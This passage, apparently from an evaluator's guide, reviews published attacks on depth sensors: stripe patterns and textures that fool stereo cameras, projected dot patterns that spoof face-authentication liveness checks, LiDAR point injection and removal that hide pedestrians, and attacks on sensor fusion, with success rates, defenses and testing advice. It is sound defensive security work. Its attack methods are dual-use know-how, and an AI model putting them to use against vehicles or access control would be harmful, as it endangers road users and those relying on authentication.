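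Slipping by one stripe is an error of 4.2 pixels in either direction, yet it adds 10 meters one way and removes only 3.3 the other. Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so a pixel matters more when the disparity is small. For a small error Δd, the depth changes by about:

ΔZ ≈ Z² / (f × B) × Δd

A one-pixel disparity error changes the depth estimate by about 1.2 meters at a distance of 10 meters, and by about 4.8 meters at 20 meters. The approximation becomes inaccurate when the error is a large fraction of the disparity, so the following table gives exact values for the example camera.

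| True distance | Correct disparity | Reading if disparity is 1 pixel too small | Reading if disparity is 1 pixel too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 16.8 pixels | 5.3 m | 4.7 m |
| 10 m | 8.4 pixels | 11.4 m | 8.9 m |
| 20 m | 4.2 pixels | 26.3 m | 16.2 m |
| 40 m | 2.1 pixels | 76.4 m | 27.1 m |

### Simple patterns against real cameras

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) use simple repeating patterns to control the distance that a stereo system reports for a real obstacle. They can design the patterns without machine learning. They trace the weakness to calibration and to how cameras sample a scene into pixels. A likely explanation is that when several matches are nearly tied, tiny differences decide which one the system picks. The edge of a stripe rarely falls on the same part of a pixel in both images, and warping the images to line up their rows blends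 neighboring pixels, so a false match can score slightly better than the true one.

The tests covered two widely used classical algorithms (BM and SGBM), three neural networks (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch) and SGM-DDC, a model that fuses stereo with LiDAR. They also covered two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, the attack could make an obstacle appear up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer. These are maximum shifts, so they don't measure the typical error or the attack's success rate.

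University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the driving experiment. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made the perception system of the vehicle behind judge part of that car to be too close. Projecting the pattern for half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 kilometers an hour, at which a car covers about 5.6 meters in half a second. The braking result is stronger evidence than an altered depth map because the error led to an action. However, the experiment demonstrates an error that makes an object seem too close, and making a truck seem farther away than it is would be a different failure, with no braking to reveal it.

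Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that such patterns "can also happen naturally," and the release gives stripes on a fence and other regularly spaced objects as examples. Trucks have many repeating features, such as grilles, ladders and corrugated sides, so an evaluator who finds a depth error on a plain truck should check for these before suspecting an attack.

Pictures painted to amuse people can also cause errors. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* uses almost 3,000 scenes in which something flat looks three-dimensional, and finds that they seriously mislead both single-camera and stereo models. In *Evaluation of the effect of optical illusion images on drone collision avoidance*, Kawaoka, Ebine and Mori (2024) produced depth errors with trick art, using simulation and a commercial stereo camera, and found in a simulator that such errors could make a drone hit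 an obstacle. Correct matching would show that a painting is flat, but learned models also pick up cues such as shading and perspective during training, and those cues probably override matching where it is weak.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that state-of-the-art defenses did not stop their attack, and they propose one that uses similarity scores, which rate how well two image regions match. A repeating pattern produces several nearly equal high scores, while an ordinary textured surface produces only one high score. The software can detect the nearly equal scores and suppress the resulting depth error. According to the university, the version for classical algorithms recognizes repeated patterns and keeps the system from selecting a wrong depth, while for neural networks the team changed the models themselves.

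The approach addresses the cause of the error, so it should help with fences as well as attackers. Its weakness is that if the software discards the doubtful depth and has nothing to replace it with, the depth map has a hole where the truck is, which may suit an attacker who wanted to hide the truck. An attacker who knows about the defense could also try a slightly irregular pattern that makes one false match clearly better than the other candidates.

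### Why the earlier attacks stayed in the computer

The first attacks on stereo networks, published in 2021 and 2022, added noise across the entire image. The later ones were universal, meaning that one noise pattern worked on many different scenes. Liu and colleagues explain that these attacks were never practical on a road. Most of them changed the left and right images separately, but a real object appears in both images and can't be painted differently for each camera. The attacker would also have had to insert the noise into the video stream while the system was running, and someone with that access would have little need for an adversarial pattern.

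*DoubleStar* (2021) used light to give each camera a different input. The attacker shines projectors at the stereo camera so that a bright orb appears in each image. The software treats the two orbs as one object and calculates its distance, so it detects an obstacle where there is none. Moving the orbs changes the false distance. Liu and colleagues point out that the attack needs live projection and works reliably only in dim surroundings.

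A printed patch avoids these difficulties, but Xing and colleagues found that the noise from earlier attacks lost most of its effect when shrunk to the size of a patch. They placed a small patch of repeated texture 7 meters away in a driving image, but it created too little ambiguity to mislead RAFT-Stereo, a widely used stereo network, which estimated its distance as 7.1 meters.

Adding horizontal gaps between the repeated pieces moved the estimate only to 7.2 meters, but vertical gaps moved it to 12.7, and a grid of both moved it to 14.1. This helps explain why plain repetition had a weak effect while simple patterns succeeded in *Illusion of Depth*. Black-and-white stripes already have sharp, regular gaps, unlike tiles of noisy texture laid edge to edge. The two teams also tested different networks, so the comparison isn't exact.

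Xing and colleagues then optimized the gaps and the texture together. They searched for a patch with a disparity near zero, which corresponds to infinite distance in a stereo system. The optimization also favored values close to pure black or white and continuous areas of one shade, which produced crisp shapes instead of fine noise.

Xing and colleagues scored the patches by D1 error, which is usually the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true value. They counted a pixel only if it also appeared several times farther away than it is. On images from KITTI, a standard set of driving scenes, patches made from the earlier noise caused a D1 error of at most 8% on any of five networks. The new patch caused 55% on PSMNet, 92% on STTR and 97% on DeepPruner. They acknowledge that the older methods were never meant for patches, so the fairer comparison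 is with their own grid without optimized gaps, which reached 55% on DeepPruner but only 5% on STTR.

The networks also placed the printed patches too far away, but by less than in the digital test. Xing and colleagues stuck the patches to a white board and photographed the scene with one phone, moving it by hand between the left and right pictures. They attribute the weaker effect to changing light and imprecise camera positions. To avoid the positioning problem, they used an Intel RealSense D435i, which has both cameras in one housing. The patches disrupted its depth maps, even when tilted. The evidence for this consists of example images, so it shows that the attack can work on a commercial camera but not how often it does.

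### Patches that work on unfamiliar networks

An attacker on the road usually doesn't know which matching software a system runs. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by optimizing patches against each of nine stereo networks and trying them on the other eight, for a total of 72 pairs. They required each patch to appear in both images, shifted by the true disparity, as a physical patch would.

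Attacks on all four stages worked when the attacker had full access to the network, and those on the later stages generally worked best. Nearly all of them failed on unfamiliar networks. Patches aimed at feature extraction caused errors in less than a tenth of the patch area in 85% of pairs. That share was 92% for patches aimed at the cost volume and 100% for those aimed at the last two stages. Optimizing patches against several networks at once, a common remedy in other fields, did not meaningfully improve the results. The patches seem to have exploited the internal details of one network rather than a weakness common to all.

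The team's alternative, PatchHunter, chooses from about 44,000 combinations of visual properties, including shape, color, holes, repetition, texture and blur, rather than adjusting individual pixels. The search program tries a combination, measures how much the depth output changes and uses the result to choose the next one. It needs no access to the network's internals, and 800 tries were enough.

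The winning patterns looked different but tended to share repeated blocks, closely spaced holes and sharp edges. Repetition produces ties in the cost volume, holes violate the smoothness assumption in aggregation, and sharp edges keep the repeats distinct. On the networks they were designed for, the patterns caused errors in 62% to 90% of the patch area. All 72 transfers to other networks now caused errors in more than a tenth of the area, and 60% of them caused errors in more than half.

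In a physical test, Liu and colleagues drove a ground vehicle with two industrial cameras toward two printed patches, one optimized pixel by pixel and one built from the three shared properties. They tested the patches against two strong networks, Mocha and Monster. The figures below give the share of each patch's area where the networks estimated the wrong disparity.

| Distance to the patches | Optimized pixel by pixel | Built from the shared properties |
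|---|---|---|
| 2–4 m | 44% | 91% |
| 4–6 m | 7% | 67% |
| 6–8 m | 4% | 37% |
| 8–10 m | 8% | 22% |

The pattern-based patch is clearly better, including in shadow, where it reached 43% compared with 5% for the other patch. But its effect drops by three-quarters within 10 meters. The patches were about a meter across. To fill as much of the image at 40 meters as it did at 4, the pattern-based patch would have to be about 8 meters wide and 12 high, much taller than any truck. The results are therefore little evidence of how a patch would affect a camera that identifies vehicles 20 to 80 meters away, unless that camera has a much longer lens.

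The measurement also has two problems. First, the vehicle carried no LiDAR, so the researchers colored in the patches on the photographs, ran the same networks on the altered images and treated that output as the true disparity. The reference therefore came from the networks being tested. Second, the score counts only pixels inside the patch. A patch a third the size of the full one scored higher, 71% against 60%, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller scoring area is partly responsible. To find out whether a vehicle disappears, an evaluator would need to score the whole vehicle.

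Retraining helped only against known patterns. After Liu and colleagues trained three networks on patches with the shared properties, the known patterns caused almost no errors, but a new search found patterns that caused errors in 28% to 34% of the patch area.

### Covering a whole vehicle

A flat patch facing the cameras looks almost the same to both, so simulating it takes little more than shifting its image sideways between the two views. But the cameras see slightly different parts of a curved car body. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier patch attacks ignored this difference, and they design a texture for a vehicle's entire surface instead.

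The method starts with a real pair of stereo images that contains a car. A 3D detector finds the car's position, size and heading, and the software puts a digital model in its place. The software then renders the model with the same texture from each camera's calibrated position, and an optimizer adjusts the texture according to the resulting depth map. Because both views share one texture, the optimizer can only use changes that paint on a real object would produce in both.

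Earlier attacks mostly tried to make an object, such as a car, appear infinitely far away, which leaves a car-shaped hole in the depth map. In their merging attack, Zhao and colleagues instead try to give the car the same depth as its surroundings. The background is close near the wheels and far near the roof, so the optimizer uses different target depths for the lower and upper parts of the car.

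In CARLA, between 57% and 79% of an ordinary car's pixels stood out from the background depth, depending on which of five networks did the matching. With the texture, this fell to between 6% and 8%. The researchers then fed the results into Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and the simulated vehicle hit the textured car in 62% to 76% of runs. It hit cars with earlier stereo patches in at most 17% of runs, and never hit a car with an ordinary or random texture. Much of the texture's effect came from rendering it consistently across the two cameras' views. When the researchers kept the goal of merging the car into the background but rendered both images from one viewpoint, about two-thirds of the car still stood out.

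The textures also transferred to other networks. One optimized against PSMNet left 9% of the car visible to GA-Net, a similar network, and 13% to RAFT-Stereo, which works differently. These results don't necessarily contradict the transfer failures that Liu and colleagues found. A texture over a whole car covers far more pixels than a patch, and Zhao and colleagues measure how much of the car blends in, not how many disparities are wrong. They also give figures for only two transfers, while Liu and colleagues give figures for 72.

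"Full-scale" in the title refers to how much of the object the texture covers. The physical test used a 1:30-scale 3D-printed sedan and two iPhones. Across 300 pairs of photographs, at most 10% of the textured model stood out, compared with 40% or more of a plain one. This confirms that the texture still works when printed and seen in real light. It doesn't establish that the texture would hide a full-size car with dirt, reflections and seams in its wrapping, and the collisions were only simulated.

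### From a wrong depth to a wrong identification

None of these experiments tested whether a system could tell one model of vehicle from another. The effect of a depth error on identification depends on how the system uses depth.

A false distance affects identification most directly by changing the calculated size. Suppose the example camera views a 12-meter tanker from the side at 40 meters, and the tanker spans 210 pixels. If a pattern doubles the measured distance, the software calculates a length of 24 meters. If the pattern reduces the distance to two-thirds, the calculated length is 8 meters. Either result would fail a length check, even though the markings are visible in the color image. The error can also help a decoy. An 8-meter mock-up passes the check as a 12-meter tanker if its measured distance is 1.5 times the true distance.

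A pattern on part of the tanker's body can make only the middle of the tank appear closer or farther away, so the depth map may contain two short objects instead of one long cylinder. A merging attack may leave no separate object for the shape detector to examine, in which case the tanker never becomes a candidate. An illusion can also make a flat poster appear to have depth, which removes the main reason for using depth to reject posters.

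If the system identifies vehicles from color alone and uses depth only to place them on a map, the same attack leaves the label unchanged but puts the truck in the wrong place. An evaluator needs to record the depth, the label and the final action for each passage, because the depth map alone can't show whether an attack changed the identification.

### What a stereo test must include

The test has to use the same cameras, spacing and matching software that will be used in the field. Changing the spacing changes the false distances, and a patch that defeats one network may not affect another. Both cameras must take their pictures at the same instant, since a truck that moves between exposures creates a disparity error of its own. The true distance should come from an instrument independent of the stereo network, such as a surveyor's laser.

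Testers should first drive a plain truck past the system, then one with a random pattern, so that they can tell what an attack adds. Next they should test fences, ladders, grilles and slatted trailers, which have ordinary repeating patterns. The deliberate attacks should include simple stripes at several spacings as well as optimized patterns, because the stripes may work where the optimized patterns fail. For each attack, testers should run trials aimed at making the truck appear closer, making it appear farther away and blending it into the background. If the system has a defense against repetition, they should search for new patterns with that defense running.

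Tests have to cover the whole operating range and report results in meters for each part of it. The standard D1 error is unsuitable at long range because it ignores disparity errors below 3 pixels. Beyond 28 meters, the true disparity on the example camera is itself below 3 pixels, so an attack could make a truck appear infinitely far away without the error being counted. Missing depth readings have to be counted separately, because a system that discards every doubtful pixel can have a small average error and still miss the truck.

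## Testing active depth sensors, from face authentication to LiDAR

Paint that disrupts a stereo camera's depth estimates usually has little effect on a sensor that emits its own light. Such a sensor is vulnerable at its receiver, which collects any light of the right wavelength that arrives at the right moment. Most active sensors can't reliably check where that light came from, so an attacker can create false measurements by sending matching light.

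The harm depends on what the system uses depth for. A driverless car that loses part of its point cloud still has its cameras, but in face authentication, depth may be the only proof that a real face rather than a picture is in front of the camera.

### Two gates, one of which a photo opens

*DepthFake* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) studies serial 3D face authentication, which compares a face with the owner's only after it passes a liveness check. The comparison uses only the color image, because of its high resolution, so depth contributes only to the liveness check.

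The system therefore runs two checks on different data. A good photo of the owner passes the identity check because it shows the owner's features. The liveness check should reject the photo for being flat, but it does not determine whose face it is measuring. Only the liveness check protects against an attacker who has such a photo. In end-to-end tests on ten people, every fake that passed the liveness check also passed the identity check.

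Wu and colleagues attacked structured-light cameras, which project a fixed pattern of infrared dots. The camera stores an image of the pattern on a flat surface at a known distance Z₀. When a face is in view, the software measures how far each dot has shifted from its stored position and finds the distance Z from:

shift = f × B × (1/Z₀ − 1/Z)

As in stereo, f is the focal length in pixels, but B is now the distance between the projector and the camera. Since f, B and Z₀ are constants, the computed depth depends only on the shift. A dot can shift because the surface is closer or because somebody projected it to a different place, and the formula gives the same depth in both cases.

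In the attack, a neural network estimates the shape of the victim's face from a single photo. A projector then casts a dot pattern onto a print of that photo, with the dots shifted as a real face would shift them, so the camera measures the depth of a face on flat paper. Many systems also check the color image for signs of printing, so the attackers alter the photo until the software's confidence score indicates a live face.

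### How often the false face worked

The targets were three commercial face-authentication products (Tencent Cloud, Baidu Cloud and 3DiVi), all using the same model of depth camera, the Orbbec Astra Pro. The 50 victims were 40 people from two research datasets and 10 volunteers. The table gives the share of video frames that passed the liveness check.

| Software | Depth check only | Depth and color checks | Depth and color checks, volunteers only |
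|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | 73.3% | 55.5% | 72.5% |
| Baidu Cloud | 68.8% | 48.0% | 61.1% |
| 3DiVi | 96.0% | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The attack's overall success rate against the depth check alone was 79.4%. For both checks together, the paper's abstract gives 59.4%, but its results section gives 57.4%, which fits the table. The attack worked better on the volunteers because some of the dataset photos were poor, so the overall rate probably understates the danger from an attacker with a clear portrait.

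How often an attack succeeds per attempt depends on how many consecutive frames the device requires, as well as on the share of frames that pass. Wu and colleagues also attacked a complete access-control device from Baidu, and on average 61% of frames passed. The longest unbroken run of successful frames ranged from 6 to 26 across ten victims. A device that opens after one successful frame would have admitted the attacker in all ten cases, one that required 10 in a row would have done so in six, and one that required 30 in none. For this reason, the standard error rates for spoof detection count whole presentations. Requiring a long run also makes the device slower for its owner, so a test has to measure both attack success and delay.

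Raising both liveness thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8 helped less. It cut the attack's success rate on volunteers from 71% to 48% for Tencent, from 96% to 64% for Baidu and from 99.5% to 79% for 3DiVi.

The laboratory conditions favored the attacker, who had time to align the photo and the pattern. Small misalignments sharply reduced the success rate. The attacker's pattern had to replace the device's own, which requires undisturbed access to the front of the device. Such access is plausible at an unattended side door but much less so at a staffed border gate. The attacker also needed a camera of the same model and the software's confidence scores, which a finished product may not reveal.

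Apple's Face ID uses structured light too, but Wu and colleagues did not test it. They also did not test face systems that use time-of-flight or stereo sensors, or systems that check an infrared image alongside the depth map. Their results are not evidence for or against any of these.

They propose changing the dot pattern unpredictably, so that an attacker can't prepare the false one in advance. They also suggest checking how much of the scene has depth, because a small projector covers the face but not the whole room behind it. They give no test results for either proposal. The published rates describe products as they were in 2023, so an evaluator has to repeat the attack on the product's current dot pattern and software.

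### When shape decides identity

Some systems use depth both to check liveness and to identify a person by the shape of the face. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) used light to attack this kind of recognition in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, a paper for the 2023 computer vision conference CVPR.

Li and colleagues attacked a scanner that projects stripes whose brightness rises and falls like a wave. For each pixel, the software works out the phase, which is the position within the wave, and converts it to depth. To design the attack, they needed a gradient from the recognition result back through the 3D reconstruction to the projected light. Ordinary reconstruction blocks that gradient because it matches whole pixels, and a jump from one pixel to the next has no slope. They therefore adjusted the phase, which varies smoothly, and rounded to whole pixels only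 at the end.

One version of the attack alters the scanner's own stripes. The other adds light from a second projector, so the researchers also had to predict how skin would reflect the mixture. They used a standard model of matte surfaces:

I = a × n · (s₁ + s₂)

I is the brightness of a point on the face, a is the share of light the skin reflects, and n is the direction the surface faces. s₁ is the scanner's light and s₂ is the attacker's. The dot product makes a surface brightest when it faces the light directly. A neural network estimates a and n from a photograph. The model is an approximation because real skin is translucent. The search also turned and shifted the simulated face at random so that the attack would still work if the head moved slightly.

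Li and colleagues measured how often their attack achieved two goals. Evasion, which they call dodging, succeeds when the system takes the face for anyone else. Impersonation succeeds only when the system names a particular person, whom the researchers chose at random. Against five point-cloud classifiers (PointNet, two versions of PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet), evasion worked in 93% to 99% of cases and impersonation in 26% to 62%, with an average of 47%. The attack also fooled FR3DNet, which uses depth images, but the researchers give only examples of this, not a success rate.

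Which of the two goals matters depends on the system. An attacker who evades recognition on a stolen phone still can't unlock it, so the evasion rate is almost useless as a measure of the phone's security. But an attacker trying to get past a camera that searches a crowd for wanted people only needs to evade recognition.

These rates come from simulations in which the attacker had full access to the network. When Li and colleagues tried evasion patterns on a network other than the one the patterns were designed for, between 17% and 54% worked. In the physical tests, projected light distorted real scans, but on a scanner the team had built. They did not test any commercial product or liveness check.

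### Masks with real relief

A lifelike mask has the three-dimensional shape of a face, so an attacker using one does not need to feed false light to a depth sensor. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *UiAs*, tested such masks on face unlock in phones and tablets from four unnamed manufacturers. Flat fakes failed on all of the devices, but the masks unlocked them in 37% to 83% of attempts, depending on the manufacturer. A product's rejection of photos is therefore weak evidence that it will reject masks. The figures do not separate devices that sense depth from those that use only a camera, so they do not measure how often depth sensing fails. Each custom mask cost about $2,000, which an attacker seeking a large bank transfer could afford.

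Chen and colleagues propose checking the material of a face instead of its shape, using radar and sound waves, which skin reflects differently from silicone or resin. Their system correctly classified 93% of presentations for people who were not in its training data. In a preliminary trial with three participants, detectors that used only radar or only sound were right 93% to 96% of the time on a familiar face, but only 57% to 62% of the time on a new one, where guessing would score 50%. A vendor's liveness figures therefore mean little unless the test subjects were absent from the training data. Even 93% accuracy would be low for a phone that its owner unlocks dozens of times a day.

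### Adding and removing LiDAR points

The earlier a false pulse reaches a LiDAR, the nearer the point it creates. The attacker can move points only along the beam's direction. If the attacker records a pulse and sends it back, the false point will be farther from the sensor than the attacker is. To place a point closer than that, the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will send its next pulse, which is possible with older LiDARs because they fire in a fixed rhythm.

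Removal attacks use the same effect to hide real objects. The false light overpowers the true echo, so the sensor records the point in the wrong place. An attacker who can predict the pulses can shift points so close to the sensor that its software discards them. Otherwise, the attacker can flood the receiver with rapid pulses, which scatter the points to random distances. In both cases, no cluster of points has the shape of the person or car.

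In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) examined nine LiDARs, whereas almost all earlier work had used one, the Velodyne VLP-16. On that older model, they injected more than 6,000 false points across a field over 80 degrees wide, compared with about 200 points in earlier injection attacks. The points formed recognizable cars and people, with errors of about 10 centimeters within a frame, although the whole shape jumped by about 35 centimeters between frames. A car just ahead normally returns about 2,000 points, so an attacker could now draw an entire car instead of searching for a sparse pattern that a detector mistakes for one.

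The VLP-16 was also the only LiDAR on which the researchers could draw a chosen shape. Manufacturers added features to newer models to stop neighboring LiDARs from interfering with each other, and these features also hinder attackers.

Randomized timing varies when the LiDAR fires each pulse. The attacker's guess is therefore off by a time Δt, and the false point lands c × Δt / 2 from its intended place, where c is the speed of light. Across five LiDARs, the typical position error ranged from 1.5 to 110 meters.

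In pulse coding, also called fingerprinting, a LiDAR sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accepts only pairs with the right gap. Random pulses sometimes match by chance, and about 110 false points got through on the Hesai XT32, the coded LiDAR in the study.

| LiDAR | Detectors fooled by a false car | Success at hiding a real car | Simulated crashes, attack from 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16, neither feature | 80–100% | Baseline | 10 of 10 |
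| Helios, randomized timing | 2–54% | 35% lower on average | 10 of 10 |
| XT32, coded pulses | About 3% lower on average | 63% lower on average | 0 of 10 |

The detector figures come from simulations based on each sensor's measured behavior. Coding barely reduces false cars because a hundred points are enough for many detectors to report a car. It works much better against removal because most of the real car's points survive. In the crash simulation, the car still disappeared from some of the XT32's frames, but probably not enough to defeat the software that tracks objects over time.

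The detector's training data mattered as much as the sensor. Sato and colleagues tested versions of one detector, PointPillars, trained on different driving datasets. The version trained on the nuScenes dataset detected the false car every time, however strongly the LiDAR randomized its timing. The version from Baidu's Apollo software detected it 10% of the time on average. The nuScenes version can detect a car from as few as 10 points, so false cars easily fool it, but real cars are hard to hide from it. A LiDAR's resistance to spoofing therefore has to be measured with the detector that will use its data.

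The Ouster OS1-32 lost only 28 points under attack, but this result could mislead a buyer. The sensor uses an unusual wavelength, and the researchers had no laser that matched it. An attacker with the right laser might do far better.

Randomized timing probably helps identification, as opposed to detection, more than these figures suggest. If the road-watching system used a LiDAR instead of its stereo pair, a false tanker with 10-centimeter errors could pass a check on length and shape. Points scattered over 26 meters, as on one of the randomized LiDARs, might still register as "vehicle" but not as a specific model of tanker. Randomized timing offers no such extra help against removal.

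### Vehicles at road speed

Most of these measurements used stationary sensors a few meters from the attacker. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an attack, PLA-LiDAR, between two moving vehicles, but they drove at similar speeds, so the target hardly moved relative to the attacker. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked from the roadside while a car approached at up to 60 kilometers an hour from 110 meters away. They were trying to hide a pedestrian who stood beside the lane.

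The researchers also developed an adaptive attack that gets around pulse coding. More frequent pulses are more likely to match the code by chance, but they overheat the attacker's laser, so the attack sends them only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden. In stationary tests on two coded LiDARs, it removed at least 96% of the points in a limited area, compared with at most about 20% for the earlier attack. One of the two, the XT32, had avoided every crash in the earlier simulation. The share of points removed on the XT32 fell to 38% when the attacker tried to cover a field 60 degrees wide, so the attack can hide a person or a car but not the whole scene.

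The next table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian, with and without an attack on a car traveling at 60 kilometers an hour. The first LiDAR, a Livox Horizon, randomizes its timing, and the second, a Hesai AT128, codes its pulses.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
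| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 meters away, roughly the car's braking distance at that speed, excluding the driver's reaction time. On the AT128, the attack was fully effective beyond 40 meters. Its 50% success rate between 20 and 30 meters is no evidence that it worked at that range, because the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack. The two LiDARs also used different detectors, so the difference between their results does not measure the benefit of coding.

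A human drove the car in these tests. To test whether the attack could cause a crash, Sato and colleagues used a self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and had an older LiDAR. At up to 5 kilometers an hour, the vehicle hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. At 15 kilometers an hour, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The researchers did not test any commercial robotaxis, which may have their own defenses. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, adds that removing LiDAR points leads to a collision only if the vehicle's sensor fusion relies mainly on the LiDAR and the attack continues with little interruption.

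False points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacks software that locates a vehicle by matching its point cloud to a map, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends such attacks to city streets and indoor spaces. The defense proposed in *D-SLAMSpoof* compares the movement estimated from LiDAR with the movement estimated from the vehicle's motion sensors, which laser light does not affect. If a drone reports where it identified a vehicle, this kind of attack could make the reported location wrong even when the identification is correct.

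### Noticing an attack and measuring through it

Flooding a LiDAR with pulses produces a conspicuously random point cloud. Sato and colleagues expect that software could detect this easily, and they recommend that the vehicle then slow down. But detecting the attack does not restore objects missing from the point cloud, such as a pedestrian. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the jammed point cloud is so close to noise that it lacks the structure needed to recover the scene. A defense that preserves the measurement therefore has to work inside the sensor, before the point cloud is produced.

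Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, built a prototype LiDAR chip for this purpose. Its design varies both the gap between two pulses and their relative strength, and accepts an echo only if both match:

|measured gap − sent gap| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε

Here τ and ε are the errors that the receiver tolerates. A dark or distant surface weakens both pulses equally, so the ratio of their strengths stays the same. If the first pulse leaves with five-thirds the strength of the second, a true echo returns with that ratio. False pulses that happen to match the gap will usually have the wrong ratio.

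With a pedestrian 40 meters away, the attack ruined every measurement made without the code, while 73% of those made with it survived. The experiment took place indoors. The researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and checked the recorded echoes afterwards, rather than on the chip as they arrived. They tested the original flood of pulses, not the adaptive attack that defeats codes based only on timing. Stopping an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require a separate defense, because those pulses already have the correct gap and ratio.

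Another type of LiDAR, FMCW, sends out light of steadily changing frequency and compares the echo with the outgoing beam, so it largely ignores light from other sources. Nonaka and colleagues say it has some inherent resistance to spoofing, but that its cost has kept it out of most cars.

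## Testing whether one fooled sensor defeats the combination

Stickers mainly affect cameras and false laser pulses mainly affect LiDARs, so engineers often treat sensor fusion as a defense. As long as one sensor is right, a fusion method could in principle use its data to reach the correct result.

### What the intact sensors could still provide

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured how well a detector finds cars when one of its three inputs is attacked. The inputs are a color image, a depth map made with LiDAR and a depth map made with a stereo pair, all from KITTI driving scenes. They altered one input at a time, changing no pixel by more than a sixteenth of its range. For comparison, they trained detectors that never use the attacked input. The table gives average precision for cars.

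| Attacked input | Detector that uses all three inputs | Detector that uses only the two intact inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.935 | – |
| Color image | 0.143 | 0.904 |
| LiDAR depth map | 0.016 | 0.932 |
| Stereo depth map | 0.036 | 0.928 |

The two intact inputs were enough to find nearly all the cars, but the detector that also received the corrupted input missed most of them. A version that averaged the outputs of three separate networks did no better. An average may not follow the majority, because one extreme value can outweigh the rest. If two networks give a car a raw score of 3 and an attack pushes the third to −20, the average is about −4.7, although the median is still 3.

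These were digital attacks by someone with full knowledge of the model. The stereo result also needs careful interpretation because the researchers altered only the finished depth map, while paint on a real truck would change both the depth map and the color image.

If a system has only two sensors, and the camera reports a tanker while the depth sensor reports nothing, the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. An attacker who fools either sensor can hide a real tanker if the system requires both to agree, or create a false one if the system accepts a report from either.

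The argument for fusion is also weaker for identification than for detection. A color image and a depth map can each show that a vehicle is present, so one can still detect it if the other is fooled. But depth can't distinguish the tanker being sought from a milk tanker with the same body. Once an attacker has changed the markings, any fusion method can at best withhold an identification.

### How one error spreads through a trained model

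Suppose a model estimates a truck's distance by weighting two sensors:

estimate = w × camera distance + (1 − w) × LiDAR distance

If both sensors are right in every training example, every value of w, the camera's weight, gives the right answer, so training doesn't teach the model what to do when the sensors disagree. If an attack later shifts the camera's distance by 10 meters, the estimate shifts by 10w meters, which is 1 meter if w is 0.1 and 9 meters if w is 0.9. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, showed that even a linear fusion model is not guaranteed to be robust to noise in one source.

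Inside a neural network, the same thing happens to features. Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with a layer that mixes two camera features, a₁ and a₂, with three LiDAR features, b₁ to b₃. Each fused feature c is a weighted sum:

c = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + v₃b₃

If an attack changes a₁ by Δ, then c changes by w₁ × Δ. The error also enters every other fused feature that gives a₁ a nonzero weight. The LiDAR features are still correct, but the later layers receive only the fused features. A small weight limits the damage only if Δ is also small, and the attacker is searching for inputs that make Δ large.

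A sensor that usually has little influence can still decide the result under attack. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, found this in AVOD, a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR features. They paired images with LiDAR data from different scenes, in 360,000 combinations. AVOD followed the LiDAR for 91% of the bounding boxes, so the image seemed to matter little. Yet when they optimized small changes to the image alone, 94% of the vehicles disappeared from the output. Swapping in ordinary images measures the camera's typical influence, which can be much smaller than its influence when someone has designed the image to cause an error.

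A second attack used a single patch optimized to work on any vehicle. It hid 64% of vehicles, while patches of random noise in the same places hid none. Both attacks were digital, and the attacker had full access to the model.

Keeping the fusion layers secret may do little to prevent attacks. Yang and colleagues tested a model that recognizes kitchen activities from video frames, motion and sound, and normally names the correct verb for 59% of clips. They designed attacks using only one input's feature network, without the fusion layers or the other two inputs, and the model's accuracy fell below 2%. The attacker needed that feature network, but developers often build on published ones.

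### Patches on the road and on the vehicle

In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng and colleagues used printable patches to attack six fusion models through the camera. The models detect objects in nuScenes, a set of driving scenes recorded with six cameras and a LiDAR. All six models combine raw data or features, and the attacker had full access to each one.

The researchers first mapped which parts of an image an attacker could exploit. They let an optimizer change any pixel, but charged it for every area it altered:

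minimize (detection scores)² + λ × (strength of the changes)²

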